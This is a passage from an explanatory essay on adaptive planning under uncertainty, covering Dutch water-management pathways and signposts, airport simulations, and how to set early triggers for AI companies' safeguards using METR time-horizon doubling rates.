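Haasnoot and colleagues compare the map to a metro map. Time runs from left to right, so planners, unlike metro passengers, cannot travel back. Each action is a line of its own colour, which ends in a terminal where the action reaches its tipping point. Circles mark the transfer stations where planners can change to another action.

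Their schematic example covers a hundred years. The current policy begins to miss its targets after four years, and planners then have four actions to choose from. Actions A and D meet the targets for the rest of the century in every climate scenario. Action B lasts only about five more years, after which planners must change to A, C or D. Action C lasts the whole century in every scenario except scenario X, where planners eventually have to change to A, B or D. These choices make nine pathways.

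Before they look at costs, planners can see from the map that they have to act soon, that B gives them very little extra time, and that choosing C means taking a chance on scenario X. But every pathway on the map meets the minimum targets, so they cannot use the map alone to pick the best one. A scorecard next to the map therefore rates each of the nine pathways on relative cost, effect on the targets and side effects.

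A planner who compared only how long the actions last would pick A or D and never have to choose again. The method's developers later drew the same kind of map for an invented river, where the scorecard led to a different choice. Dry spells made the river too shallow for boats on an average of 29 days a year, and the planners wanted to cut that to about seven. The two lasting actions were to replace the fleet with small ships and to dredge on a large scale. Medium-sized ships would help only briefly. Small-scale dredging would work for most of the century, but for less time in the most severe climate scenario.

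Replacing the fleet immediately was expensive, and immediate large-scale dredging meant intensive work before anyone knew whether the river needed it. Either choice would also lead to *lock-in*, in which an earlier decision leaves few options open later. The developers preferred to start with small-scale dredging, then move if necessary to large-scale dredging or small ships, or add medium-sized ships to the dredging. They chose to start this way, even though small-scale dredging might fail, because it let them put off the large expense until they knew more about the climate.

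This reasoning favours cheap first steps, and it can favour them too much if planners overlook the cost of changing course. A second action may require modifying or removing the first. When researchers included these transfer costs, some pathways became much less attractive. The results also depended on the timing of the tipping points and on the discount rate, which sets how much less future costs count than present ones.

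### Fresh water from the IJsselmeer

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the whole procedure on the lower Rhine delta, focusing on the IJsselmeer, a lake separated from the sea by a long dam. The IJsselmeer and the neighbouring Markermeer are the region's main store of fresh water. In dry periods, farmers irrigate with this water, and water managers use it to flush out salt and maintain lake and canal levels.

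Success meant a hundred years without floods and with enough fresh water, allowing for a shortage once every ten years. European law on water and habitats added the condition that the plan should not harm nature. The futures came from four national scenarios. Summer rainfall rose by 2.8 per cent in the mildest and fell by 19 per cent in the most severe. The population, then 16 million, shrank to 12 million or grew to 24 million by 2100.

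To protect the surrounding land from flooding as the sea rose, engineers could either let the lake rise with the sea and raise its dikes, so that surplus water would still drain out by gravity, or hold the lake at its present level with very large pumps. This choice also affected the supply of fresh water, because a higher lake stores more of it. If the government chose pumps, it would rule out the options that involved raising the lake.

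For fresh water, the authors compared ten actions. They rated costs on a scale from 0, for little or none, to +++.

| Action | Lasts until about | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake level vary more under the current policy | 2030–2040 | 0 |
| Send more Rhine water to the lake during droughts | 2040 | 0 |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | 0 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 | + |
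| Let the lake fall by 0.6 m in dry periods and accept obstructions to shipping | 2060–2070 | + |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring and adapt the regional infrastructure | 2070–2090 | + |
| Let the lake fall by 0.8 m in dry periods and adapt the infrastructure | 2100 | ++ |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring and adapt the regional infrastructure | After 2100 | ++ |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | ++ |
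| Turn farmland over to nature or towns | After 2100 | + |

The paper estimates that the current policy would last about 30 years and that small improvements could add another ten. It rules out starting with one of the large actions, since that might prove unnecessary and would still be available later. Side effects also complicate the choice. Raising the lake would drown the shallows where many species live, and sending more water to it would leave less for the western branches of the Rhine, which hold back salt from the sea.

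The paper uses three imagined types of people to choose among the pathways. The "hierarchist" trusts government to control nature and prefers to manage the lake level. The "egalitarian" puts the environment and fairness first and would adapt farming to the water available. The "individualist" trusts markets and technology and hopes for better crops and more efficient water use. Their preferred pathways overlapped at the beginning, and the paper concludes that all three could agree on a first step such as using water more efficiently. The points where the pathways diverged became the plan's decision points.

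Under the resulting plan, the government would start modestly, by letting the lake level vary more and encouraging the regions to use water efficiently. According to the paper's calculations, the country might eventually need a lake level as high as 1.5 metres, though not before about 2080. The government would keep that option open with planning rules, for example by allowing only adaptable buildings outside the dikes, and would pay for research on hardier crops. It would also have designs ready for when a sluice or dam was due for maintenance, or for a dry year, when the public would be more willing to support new works. The plan's signposts included the area of farmland and the crops grown there, which change slowly and are easy to monitor.

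The researchers acknowledged that their trial lacked a model of the delta fast enough to run many actions through many futures. They also had no model results for actions that reduced demand, so they worked out estimates with the regional water boards. They considered a proper computer exploration crucial for better dates.

One of those dates changed before the paper was published. Newer model results showed that the pathways would limit shortages to one in a hundred years, a much stricter standard than the intended one in ten. Under the intended standard, the current policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. The advice to begin with cheap improvements still holds, but the government would have two more decades to make them.

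The sell-by dates also left out lead time, so planners would have to decide earlier than the map shows. The map works best when planners can reduce their aims to one main objective. The authors could use two because they had only two flood actions to consider, but they noted that the Dutch Delta Programme has to plan for several areas whose pathways affect one another. A realistic number of actions also produces too many combinations to draw by hand.

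### What planners need before they can draw a map

The IJsselmeer study began with three advantages that did not come from the method: targets, a way to convert rain and river flow into centimetres of lake water, and a list of measures that engineers and farmers mostly knew how to carry out.

A policy reaches its tipping point when it stops meeting its target, so without a target there is no tipping point. Haasnoot and colleagues observe that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague on purpose. Planners can then still rank actions, for example by saying that a higher wall will cope with more sea-level rise than a wider beach, but they cannot tell from the ranking when to switch from one action to the next.

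Planners also need a model that connects outside conditions to the performance of each action. It can be a computer program or the judgement of experienced people, but it has to show roughly which conditions will make an action fail. For a lake, much of the model is physics and arithmetic. An AI company would need to know how a measured rise in an AI system's abilities changes the chance of serious harm, and that relationship is far less settled than the one between rainfall and a lake's water level.

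A pathway can contain only actions that somebody has thought of. If every pathway on a map reaches a tipping point with no other action to switch to, planners can still see how long they have to find a new one, and can fund research. The IJsselmeer plan did this with drought-resistant crops. But planners cannot know that research will produce a replacement before the current policy fails, so they would be claiming more than they know if they drew a pathway that relied on one.

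The method also requires the support and involvement of the people affected. Uncertain Futures, an online guide to planning under uncertainty, lists this among the things planners need and recommends local intermediaries who can help to involve them.

Despite these requirements, the method has spread beyond Dutch lakes. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) mapped examples from 355 studies and examined 238 in detail, according to PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk. The subjects included coasts, farming, urban drainage, heat and ecosystems. The review covered only adaptation to climate change, so it does not show how well the method would work in a field that has no equivalent of a tide gauge.

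### When people dispute the objectives

Planners using this method have to define success in step 1, but deep uncertainty includes disagreement about how to value outcomes. A critic could fairly object that this assumes away part of the problem they set out to solve.

The three imagined perspectives are a partial answer to this objection. People who want different things may still accept the same first action. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of making more room for a river, which some people support because it is good for nature and others only because it lowers the flood risk. If such an action exists, the authority can begin without settling the argument. However, the hierarchist, the egalitarian and the individualist all chose from one map, on which every pathway met the same targets. They agreed on how much water was enough and disagreed only about how to supply it. They were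 also archetypes, and real farmers and conservationists might have agreed on less.

If the dispute is about the target, planners can redraw the map for each proposed target. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest trying different figures when policymakers will not commit to one, in the hope that the results will help them choose. The choice can matter a lot: in the IJsselmeer case, the current policy stopped being adequate about twenty years sooner under the stricter standard for shortages. If the first action is the same on every map, planners can take it before the dispute is settled. Otherwise, the method cannot settle the dispute, and somebody has to decide whose target to use.

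Objectives can also change after the plan has begun. Haasnoot and colleagues would monitor social values, such as how much risk of flood or drought people will accept, and a large enough change would lead to a reassessment. The PIK briefing goes further and treats changing the objective as a form of adaptation that planners often overlook. The townspeople might decide they would rather have a flood every fifty years than live behind a higher wall, and they would be entitled to. But a council short of money could also relax the standard just as the gauge approaches 20 centimetres, and the two decisions would look the same on the map. The council could guard against this by agreeing at the outset who may change the standard and what reasons they must give.

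## How early a trigger must be set

Both planning methods require a trigger early enough for the whole lead time to pass before the current action reaches its tipping point. That lead time depends on the response, since a council can relax its flood standard at a single meeting but cannot build a sea wall that quickly. Suppose a council needs two years of gauge readings to trust a trend, three years to agree on a scheme and 15 to build it. The trigger must then come at least 20 years before the tipping point. If the council allowed only for construction, it would finish five years late.

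### Deciding what can wait

Dewar and colleagues use this condition to decide which shaping and hedging actions can wait. Planners first ask experts to judge how soon an assumption could fail, how foreseeable the failure is, and how long an action would take to work. They then follow a short decision tree.

| Will there be a warning? | Next question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Will it come early enough for the action to take effect? | Wait for the warning | Consider acting now |
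| No | Can the organisation act quickly enough after the failure for the action to help? | Wait for the failure | Consider acting now |

The town can wait for a storm forecast before it evacuates the seafront, because the forecast comes two days ahead and the evacuation takes one. Raising the wall takes longer than two days, so the town has to start before the forecast. A burst water main happens without warning, but a crew can repair it within hours. Earthquakes also happen without warning, and a bridge has to be strengthened before one brings it down.

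The tree does not account for how soon the assumption could fail. A danger that gives no warning and takes five years to prepare for would count as urgent even if it could not plausibly arise for thirty years. The RAND authors say only that planners should consider taking such actions in the near term, and leave the decision to the organisation's leaders.

Even in the "near term", Army planners could not act immediately. They could not change the budget for the next two years, only programme money for after that, so any lead time they estimated had to include the two-year wait. They also had to start some shaping actions before a signpost appeared. If a plan depends on a superior technology, the authors write, it is generally too late to start work on defeating countermeasures once the first ones appear.

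### A steady rise, and the cost of starting early

When a signpost rises at a steady rate, planners can find the latest safe trigger by subtraction:

trigger = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time)

Suppose a neighbouring town has a wall that copes with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise and would take 20 years to replace. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 10 centimetres during those 20 years, so the council must start replacing the wall when the gauge shows 40 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, the sea will rise 20 centimetres in that time, so the council must start at 30.

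If the council chooses 40 centimetres and the sea rises at the faster rate, it has only ten years before the old wall reaches its tipping point, and the town will then spend ten years below its own standard. If the council chooses 30 centimetres and the sea rises at the slower rate, it will finish the new wall 20 years before it needs one. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, spending the money 20 years early makes the wall about 80 per cent more expensive in present terms. The council will also have to choose the wall's height with 20 fewer years of evidence about the sea, and it might later find that the town needed something else.

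Acting early can also do harm. Dewar and colleagues suggest that opening diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped to break up the Soviet Union, but could have backfired if done before serious cracks appeared, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. Planners therefore cannot protect themselves simply by setting every trigger low. If a trigger is below today's reading, the action is already due.

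### When the signpost keeps doubling

Sea level changes by increments, whereas METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the time people need. The model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

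If a quantity doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) during a lead time of L months. To finish before it reaches a tipping point T, planners must start at:

trigger = T × 2^(−L/D)

If the lead time is a year and the quantity doubles every four months, it doubles three times during the work, so the trigger is one eighth of T. If it doubled every two months, it would double six times and the trigger would be one sixty-fourth of T, because halving the doubling time squares the fraction.

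For example, suppose a company believed that its safeguards would stop being enough at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, and that it needed a year to introduce better ones. Both figures are invented. The doubling times below come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 update of January (METR, 2026); a reanalysis of METR's data by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May; and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gave a rounded figure in June. None of these organisations published the triggers, which are calculated here from the formula.

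| Doubling time | Basis | Trigger as a share of T | Trigger if T is 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 1/3.6 | 44 hours |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 1/6.9 | 23 hours |
| 4.2 months | AISI, from METR's data since late 2024, at 80 per cent success | 1/7.2 | 22 hours |
| 4 months | Anthropic, recent trend | 1/8 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 1/17 | 9 hours |

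According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks in early 2026. A company that believed in the 89-day doubling time should already have started work by then, while one that believed in 196 days could have waited for a horizon nearly four times as long.

A company's actual lead time is its planned lead time multiplied by the true doubling time and divided by the assumed one. Suppose it planned for twelve months. If it assumed a doubling time of 196 days and the true figure was 89, it would have about five and a half months, and its safeguards would be more than six months late. If it assumed 89 days and the true figure was 196, it would have about two years and two months, and would finish some 14 months early.

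### Choosing a doubling time

The 196-day and 89-day figures come from the same update, and much of the gap between them comes from the choice of starting year. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and removed some flawed ones, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That would move the trigger from a tenth of T to a seventeenth, even though AI companies were improving their models no faster. For models since 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the trigger between about an eleventh and a fifth of T.

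Other choices in the analysis matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. This would matter little if the company had defined T relative to an earlier model on the same scale, since both measurements would shift together. But if T meant a real month of expert work, the error could shift the estimated date of reaching T by almost five months, assuming a four-month doubling time.

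*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also gives some reason to doubt that the fastest doublings will continue. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. According to Anthropic, its best model managed four-minute tasks in March 2024 and tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, so much of that year's growth was in the easy range. Because the 89-day figure includes that year, it may be too short for planning at longer horizons.

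In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even the slower trends mislead. On OpenAI's internal research work, Naam writes, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's own figures suggest faster growth at lower success rates. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate on tasks needing two to four hours of human work rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it reached 35 per cent, above the March rate for tasks half as long. The length of task that agents completed about a quarter of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true, and a company would have to decide which success rate matters for the danger it has in mind. An attacker who can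 try many times may need only one success in four, while someone automating a laboratory may need a far higher rate.

METR has since extended its test and reported the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart.

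For software tasks, four months is a reasonable central figure. A company that worries more about being late than about starting early could reasonably use 89 days. Neither figure should be applied to another kind of danger without new measurements.

### Growth between evaluations

If a model passes the trigger the day after an evaluation, planners won't know to respond until the next one, so the lead time should include the whole interval between evaluations. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly evaluations and 2.8 between half-yearly ones. With an 89-day doubling time, it doubles in a quarter and quadruples in half a year.

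Running the test takes time too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically needs at least one to two weeks, publication can come much later, and METR skips some releases. Suppose the company evaluates its models every three months, spends two weeks on each evaluation and six weeks deciding what to do, and then needs seven months to put the safeguards in place. These add up to a year, which puts the trigger at T/8. If the company counted only the last seven months, it would set the trigger at T/3.4.

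The formula also assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive one at a time. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Two months after adding that model to its public chart, METR added Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Someone following only the Opus models with a six-hour trigger would have seen the reading jump from just below the trigger to about twice its value. The comparison is rough because METR later corrected a mistake in its measurements. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 also ran from under three hours to just over twelve, so that model might already have passed the trigger. If one new model can double the reading, a company that wants a full year after the jump has to halve its trigger again, from an eighth of T to a sixteenth.

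AISI saw a similar jump on its own cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack that no model had finished before. A company that evaluated only newly named models would have missed that improvement.

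Outsiders have a further delay, because AI companies use models that they have not released. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that benchmark scores of the company's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had finished training one of the unreleased models in July and still had not released it in early November, which is time enough for one doubling at the four-month rate. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no change in the underlying rate, but the internal models ruled that out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their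 own successors.)

Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. The 1.9 refers to points on an index of benchmark scores, so one cannot simply divide METR's doubling time by it.

### What a time horizon leaves out

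No one has shown that AI systems become dangerous at 160 hours or at any other time horizon. METR tests models mainly on software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, using self-contained tasks that a computer can score. The human completion times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves differed widely, and models did worse on messier work. A company worried about biological weapons or large-scale fraud would need another signpost and would have to find out whether it doubles at all.

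Even for software, the company would have to justify its value of T. The formula can be used to convert an error in T into time. If two experts disagree tenfold about T, their estimates are just over three doublings apart, which is about 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and about 21 months if it doubles every 196 days. An exact threshold matters less when growth is faster, because the horizon soon passes both estimates.

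### Shorter lead times and forecast triggers

One way to reduce these difficulties is to do more of the work beforehand. If the neighbouring town had already bought the land, finished the designs and obtained the permits, it might need only eight years to build its wall. At a rise of 10 millimetres a year, it could then wait until the gauge showed 42 centimetres instead of 30. If the AI company cut its lead time from a year to three months, its trigger would rise from 20 hours to 95, assuming a four-month doubling time.

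A shorter lead time would also make the choice of doubling time matter less. With a year's lead time, the triggers for doubling times of 196 and 89 days are 44 hours and 9 hours, almost a fivefold difference. With three months, they are 116 hours and 79 hours, so the company could start on either figure without being badly wrong.

However, the company must pay for this hedge now and may design safeguards for the wrong danger. It also cannot shorten every stage by itself, because an outside reviewer needs time to examine a model and a legislature may need years to pass a law. Quarterly evaluations alone would use up the whole three months, so besides preparing in advance, the company would have to test much more often.

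The other reply is to trigger on a forecast. The company would start work when it expected the horizon to reach T within the lead time, whatever the latest reading. If the doubling time never changed, work would start on the same date as under the formula. A forecast is more useful when growth speeds up. Using AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time, a planner with a year's lead time would have set a fixed trigger at 1/2.8 of T, but the February 2026 estimate puts it at 1/5.9. If the newer estimate was right, the old trigger would leave only about seven months, whereas a forecast updated in February would have brought the start forward.

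A forecast is easier to dispute than a reading, and people who do not want to act can choose the slowest available trend. The company could limit this by naming in advance the data it will use, who will make the forecast, and what chance of being late it will accept. For more protection, it could plan on the short end of METR's interval for models since 2023, which is 107 days, and start at about an eleventh of T instead of a seventh. Expert forecasts also have errors, and a trend fitted to past models would not have predicted the jump that AISI saw in the spring of 2026. A company that relies on forecasts therefore still needs a fixed trigger, so that a high enough reading starts the work even if the forecast implies there is time.

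## Simulation studies of adaptive plans and warning signals

A planner who sets a trigger early enough to allow for lead time still assumes that a plan with triggers will do better than a fixed plan, and that the signpost will show clearly when to act. Researchers have used computer simulations to test both assumptions, mainly for an airport and for coastal and river defences.

Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Adaptive Airport Strategic Planning*, compare evidence for planning methods with evidence for medical treatments. They liken computer experiments to animal studies, games with real decision-makers to test-tube experiments, and case studies of successful plans to natural experiments. They put only a question mark next to clinical trials. By this analogy, a good simulation result is a reason to keep testing a planning method, but not yet to rely on it.

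### Two plans for Schiphol

Kwakkel and colleagues compared two thirty-year plans for Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. The organisations that run it wanted room for the airline KLM and its partners to grow, but also to limit noise and pollution for nearby residents. KLM accounted for 52 per cent of scheduled flights and might have moved many of them to Paris, so demand was very uncertain.

One plan is a conventional airport master plan, based on a forecast. The airport opens a new runway in 2020 and moves up to 70,000 flights a year to two smaller airports between 2015 and 2020, regardless of demand. In the adaptive plan, the airport reserves the land and prepares the designs but does not build the runway until a signpost reaches its trigger.

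| Signpost | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Take-offs and landings a year | More than 450,000 | Start the runway, which opens five years later |
| Take-offs and landings a year | Close to 510,000 | Move some flights to the smaller airports |
| Take-offs and landings a year | More than 510,000 | Reassess the plan |
| Area affected by noise | Up 20 per cent | Limit the slots available to airlines |
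| Area affected by noise | Up 50 per cent | Limit them further |
| Area affected by noise | Up 75 per cent | Reassess the plan |
| Area affected by noise | Down 20 per cent | Release more slots |
| Use of the crosswind runway | Up more than 10 per cent | Start the new runway |

The researchers sampled 40 combinations of population growth, wind, aircraft size and progress in engines and air traffic control. They ran each combination 50 times under each plan, with a new random history of demand each time, for a total of 2,000 simulated futures per plan. The table gives the lowest and highest values for four of the outcomes.

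| Outcome | Master plan | Adaptive plan |
|---|---|---|
| Area inside the noise contour after 30 years (km²) | 2.4–44.2 | 6.7–37.8 |
| Cumulative risk to people on the ground (index) | 0.6–2.4 | 0.7–1.9 |
| Runway capacity in use after 30 years (1 = full) | 0.06–1.2 | 0.3–1.3 |
| Flights turned away over 30 years | 0–540,449 | 0–948,461 |

The adaptive plan narrowed the range of every outcome except the number of flights turned away. Under the master plan, the airport could end up using only 6 per cent of its capacity, because it had built a runway for demand that never came. When the researchers combined five outcomes into one score, the adaptive plan avoided many of the worst results, though its best scores were slightly lower. They concluded that airports should prefer the adaptive plan.

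That conclusion depends partly on how the score treats the flights turned away. In the worst case, the adaptive plan turned away about 75 per cent more flights than the master plan, because its noise triggers restricted slots. Residents under the flight path might welcome this, but KLM would not, and an airline would probably not weight the five rescaled outcomes equally, as the researchers did. The ends of each range may also come from single runs, and because every run had its own demand history, the two plans may not have faced the same extremes.

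The demand model may also have understated how often demand changes sharply. The researchers fitted it to yearly growth at the world's thirty largest airports from 2000 to 2008. A distribution with many extreme values fitted slightly better than the one they used, but they rejected it because it could make demand fall by more than 100 per cent. Their reason was sensible, but the choice made very unusual years rarer in a study of how plans cope with them.

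A more serious limitation is that nobody in the simulation ever revises the master plan. Kwakkel and colleagues acknowledge that real managers would change it, often after lengthy renegotiation, but say they had no way to model this. The experiment therefore shows that a plan with triggers is less risky than a plan left unchanged for thirty years. It did not test the stronger claim, made by supporters of adaptive planning, that triggers agreed beforehand work better than ordinary improvisation.

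The study also left out costs. Kwakkel and colleagues argued that including them could only help the adaptive plan, which would save the price of a runway when it wasn't needed and cost about the same as the master plan when it was. *Dynamic adaptive policies* (Yzer, Walker and colleagues, 2014) later compared costs and benefits for Schiphol and found that the adaptive policy did better. Yzer and colleagues called this a first indication that adaptive policies might improve the value of very large projects. Three of the four had also written the earlier study, so the later result is not independent support.

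### When keeping options open does not pay

Water planners face a similar choice when they decide how large a reservoir to build. Suppose a city can build a large one now for $100 million, or a small one for $70 million and enlarge it in twenty years for another $70 million. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the enlargement costs about $39 million in today's money. Starting small saves $30 million if the city never needs the extra water and costs about $9 million more if it does.

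The saving depends on what the city learns in the meantime. If the rainfall records are still ambiguous after twenty years, the city may enlarge the reservoir to be safe. It will then have paid $9 million extra for an option it lacked the information to use well. Switching could also cost more than the city expects, for example if engineers have to strengthen the small dam before raising it. *Investments under non-stationarity* proposes an economic method that includes such transfer costs.

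Sometimes a large fixed investment removes the need for a trigger. In *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation illustrated for water management*, Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues (2015) simulated flood protection around the IJsselmeer, the lake whose fresh water was the subject of the 2013 pathways study. The lake drains into the sea at low tide, and a higher sea leaves less time for this. They counted the existing policy as failed after one large rise in the lake or three smaller ones within a few years. In the median run, the policy lasted about 25 years in their warmer climate scenario and 30 years in the milder one.

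Pumps with a capacity of 500 cubic metres a second postponed failure, but the policy still failed after about 55 years in the worst runs. With a capacity of 1,000 cubic metres a second, the lake rarely exceeded the limit, even in the warmer scenario with the largest rise in sea level. The researchers suggest that a risk-averse policymaker could build the larger station. The simulation did not include prices, so it cannot show whether the extra capacity would be worth buying at the start.

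The existing arrangements also failed in the runs without climate change, after a median of about 55 years. A few wet winters close together were enough to cause failure. An authority that waited for high lake levels before acting could therefore mistake a chance cluster of wet winters for climate change, or assume it was safe only because no such cluster had occurred yet.

### Choosing what to watch

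In their 2018 paper on monitoring, Haasnoot and colleagues set out five steps for choosing signposts. Planners list the plan's main decisions, tipping points and assumptions. They identify developments that could bring a decision forward or make an assumption fail, then work out what they could measure to track those developments. Next, they test whether each measurement would give a timely and reliable signal. Finally, they choose a combination of measurements that decision-makers will find convincing.

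These aims can conflict. Planners can track an outside cause, such as sea level, or the plan's performance, such as flood damage. A cause usually changes first and is less affected by other events. Flood damage is closer to what officials care about, but it also depends on how many houses people have built, and a town may go decades without a flood. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend tracking both, but not counting related measurements as separate confirmation.

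Planners also have to balance two errors. A *false alarm* is a signal to change the plan when the relevant conditions have not changed. A *missed alarm* is the absence of a signal when the plan needs to change. If planners demand stronger evidence, they will have fewer false alarms but more missed ones, and they will wait longer.

Haasnoot and colleagues suggest grading signals by their statistical significance, which is the chance of seeing such a result if nothing had changed. A signal would be strong if that chance is below 5 per cent, moderate between 5 and 15, and weak between 15 and 25. A weak signal could be enough to start a study, while building a large dike would normally require a strong one. They allow an exception for works that take 20 to 30 years, because an authority that waits for near certainty may finish too late.

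These grades are easy to misread. The paper itself treats a 5 per cent significance level as a 95 per cent probability that the climate record has changed, but that probability also depends on how plausible a change was beforehand and how often the test would detect one. A "strong" signal of an unlikely danger may therefore still be a false alarm.

### How variable weather hides a trend in the Rhine

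Haasnoot and colleagues tested possible signposts for the Rhine in a 2015 study. They used weather records from 1961 to 1995 to generate twenty hundred-year histories of rain and temperature, which all had the same climate and differed only by chance. They then gradually altered copies of each history to follow a milder and a warmer climate scenario, and fed the results into a model of the river.

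In each scenario, they recorded when a measurement moved outside the range of the twenty histories without climate change. The table gives the results for the warmer scenario. "Not by 2100" means too few runs gave a signal before the simulation ended.

| What planners would track | Half the runs give a signal by | All the runs give a signal by |
|---|---|---|
| Average flow from July to October | 2024 | 2036 |
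| Days with a flow below 1,200 m³ a second | 2029 | 2050 |
| Total yearly shortfall below 1,800 m³ a second | 2029 | 2046 |
| How often the national drought committee would be active | 2065 | 2079 |
| The low flow expected once in ten years | 2078 | 2096 |
| Days with a flow above 6,000 m³ a second | 2043 | Not by 2100 |
| The peak flow expected once in ten years | 2050 | Not by 2100 |
| Average flow from December to March | Not by 2100 | Not by 2100 |

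The average summer flow gave the earliest dependable signal. It uses readings from a whole season, so a few unusual days make little difference. An estimate of the once-in-ten-years low flow from the last thirty years of records depends on about three events. This estimate varied so much that a signal could appear and then disappear within a run, which would confuse anyone who had begun to act on it.

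Peak flows cause floods, but they were poor signposts. In the warmer scenario, the average peak across the twenty runs clearly rose, yet some individual runs showed no signal in the entire century. Dutch water managers will see only one history of the Rhine, and it could also show no signal.

The 2018 paper suggests using falling summer flow as a substitute, because the scenario with drier summers also has higher winter peaks. This is a sensible way to get an earlier warning, but it depends on drier summers and higher winter peaks occurring together, as they do in the scenario. If summers became drier without larger winter floods, planners could raise river dikes for no reason.

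In the milder scenario, none of the low-flow signposts gave a signal in half the runs by 2100. The IJsselmeer flood policy still failed after about 30 years in that scenario, although its planners would do better to monitor the sea than low flows. A slow change can use up a policy's safety margin before the change is distinguishable from ordinary variation.

The dates in the table are also less exact than they look. A few runs gave a signal as early as 2003, two years into the simulation. The altered histories started as copies of the unaltered ones, so a slight change was enough to push the driest copy outside the range. Under a stable climate, a new history would have about a one in 21 chance of being drier than all twenty others in any given year, and checking every year would create many more chances for a false alarm.

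The choice of statistical test also affects when a signal is detected. The 2018 paper used a different test and put the signal from average summer flow at about 2035 to 2045, instead of 2024. The warmer scenario has the same name in both papers, but it reaches 2 °C by 2100 in the first and 4 °C in the second. Planners can reasonably conclude that summer flow will provide a signal earlier than peak flow, but they should not rely on the exact year.

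### False and missed alarms at a Dutch sea dam

A test based on significance controls only false alarms. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, calculated the chance of both errors for every possible trigger. They took a signpost S and a trigger T, and compared today's conditions with those at the tipping point:

chance of a false alarm = P(S > T under today's conditions)

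chance of a missed alarm = P(S ≤ T under tipping-point conditions)

As planners raise the trigger, the probability of unnecessary work falls and the probability of failing to adapt rises. A good signpost has a range of triggers where both are low. Raso and colleagues multiplied each probability by the cost of that error. In their idealised example, unnecessary work costs $1 million and a failure to adapt costs $2 million. An authority with a very low trigger always acts and may waste $1 million, while one with a very high trigger never acts and may lose $2 million. A trigger between the two is worth having only if its combined expected cost is lower than that of always acting. If no trigger meets this condition, the researchers advise planners to find a better signpost or include sturdier fixed works in the plan.

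They applied this to the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometre dam between the IJsselmeer and the Wadden Sea, which must withstand any event less extreme than a one-in-10,000-year event. The authorities expect to decide around 2050 whether to change the dam again after its renovation. In the modelled plan, they would raise it if its protection fell to the one-in-5,000-year level. If protection improved to the one-in-12,000-year level, they could remove part of the outer core and make the slope more natural.

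The rate of sea-level rise was an excellent signpost for a faster rise but almost useless for fiercer storms, because it hardly changed if storms worsened while the sea kept rising at its present rate. The highest water level of each year, averaged over twenty years, gave adequate warning of both dangers. Triggers between 2.3 and 2.6 metres had the lowest combined cost.

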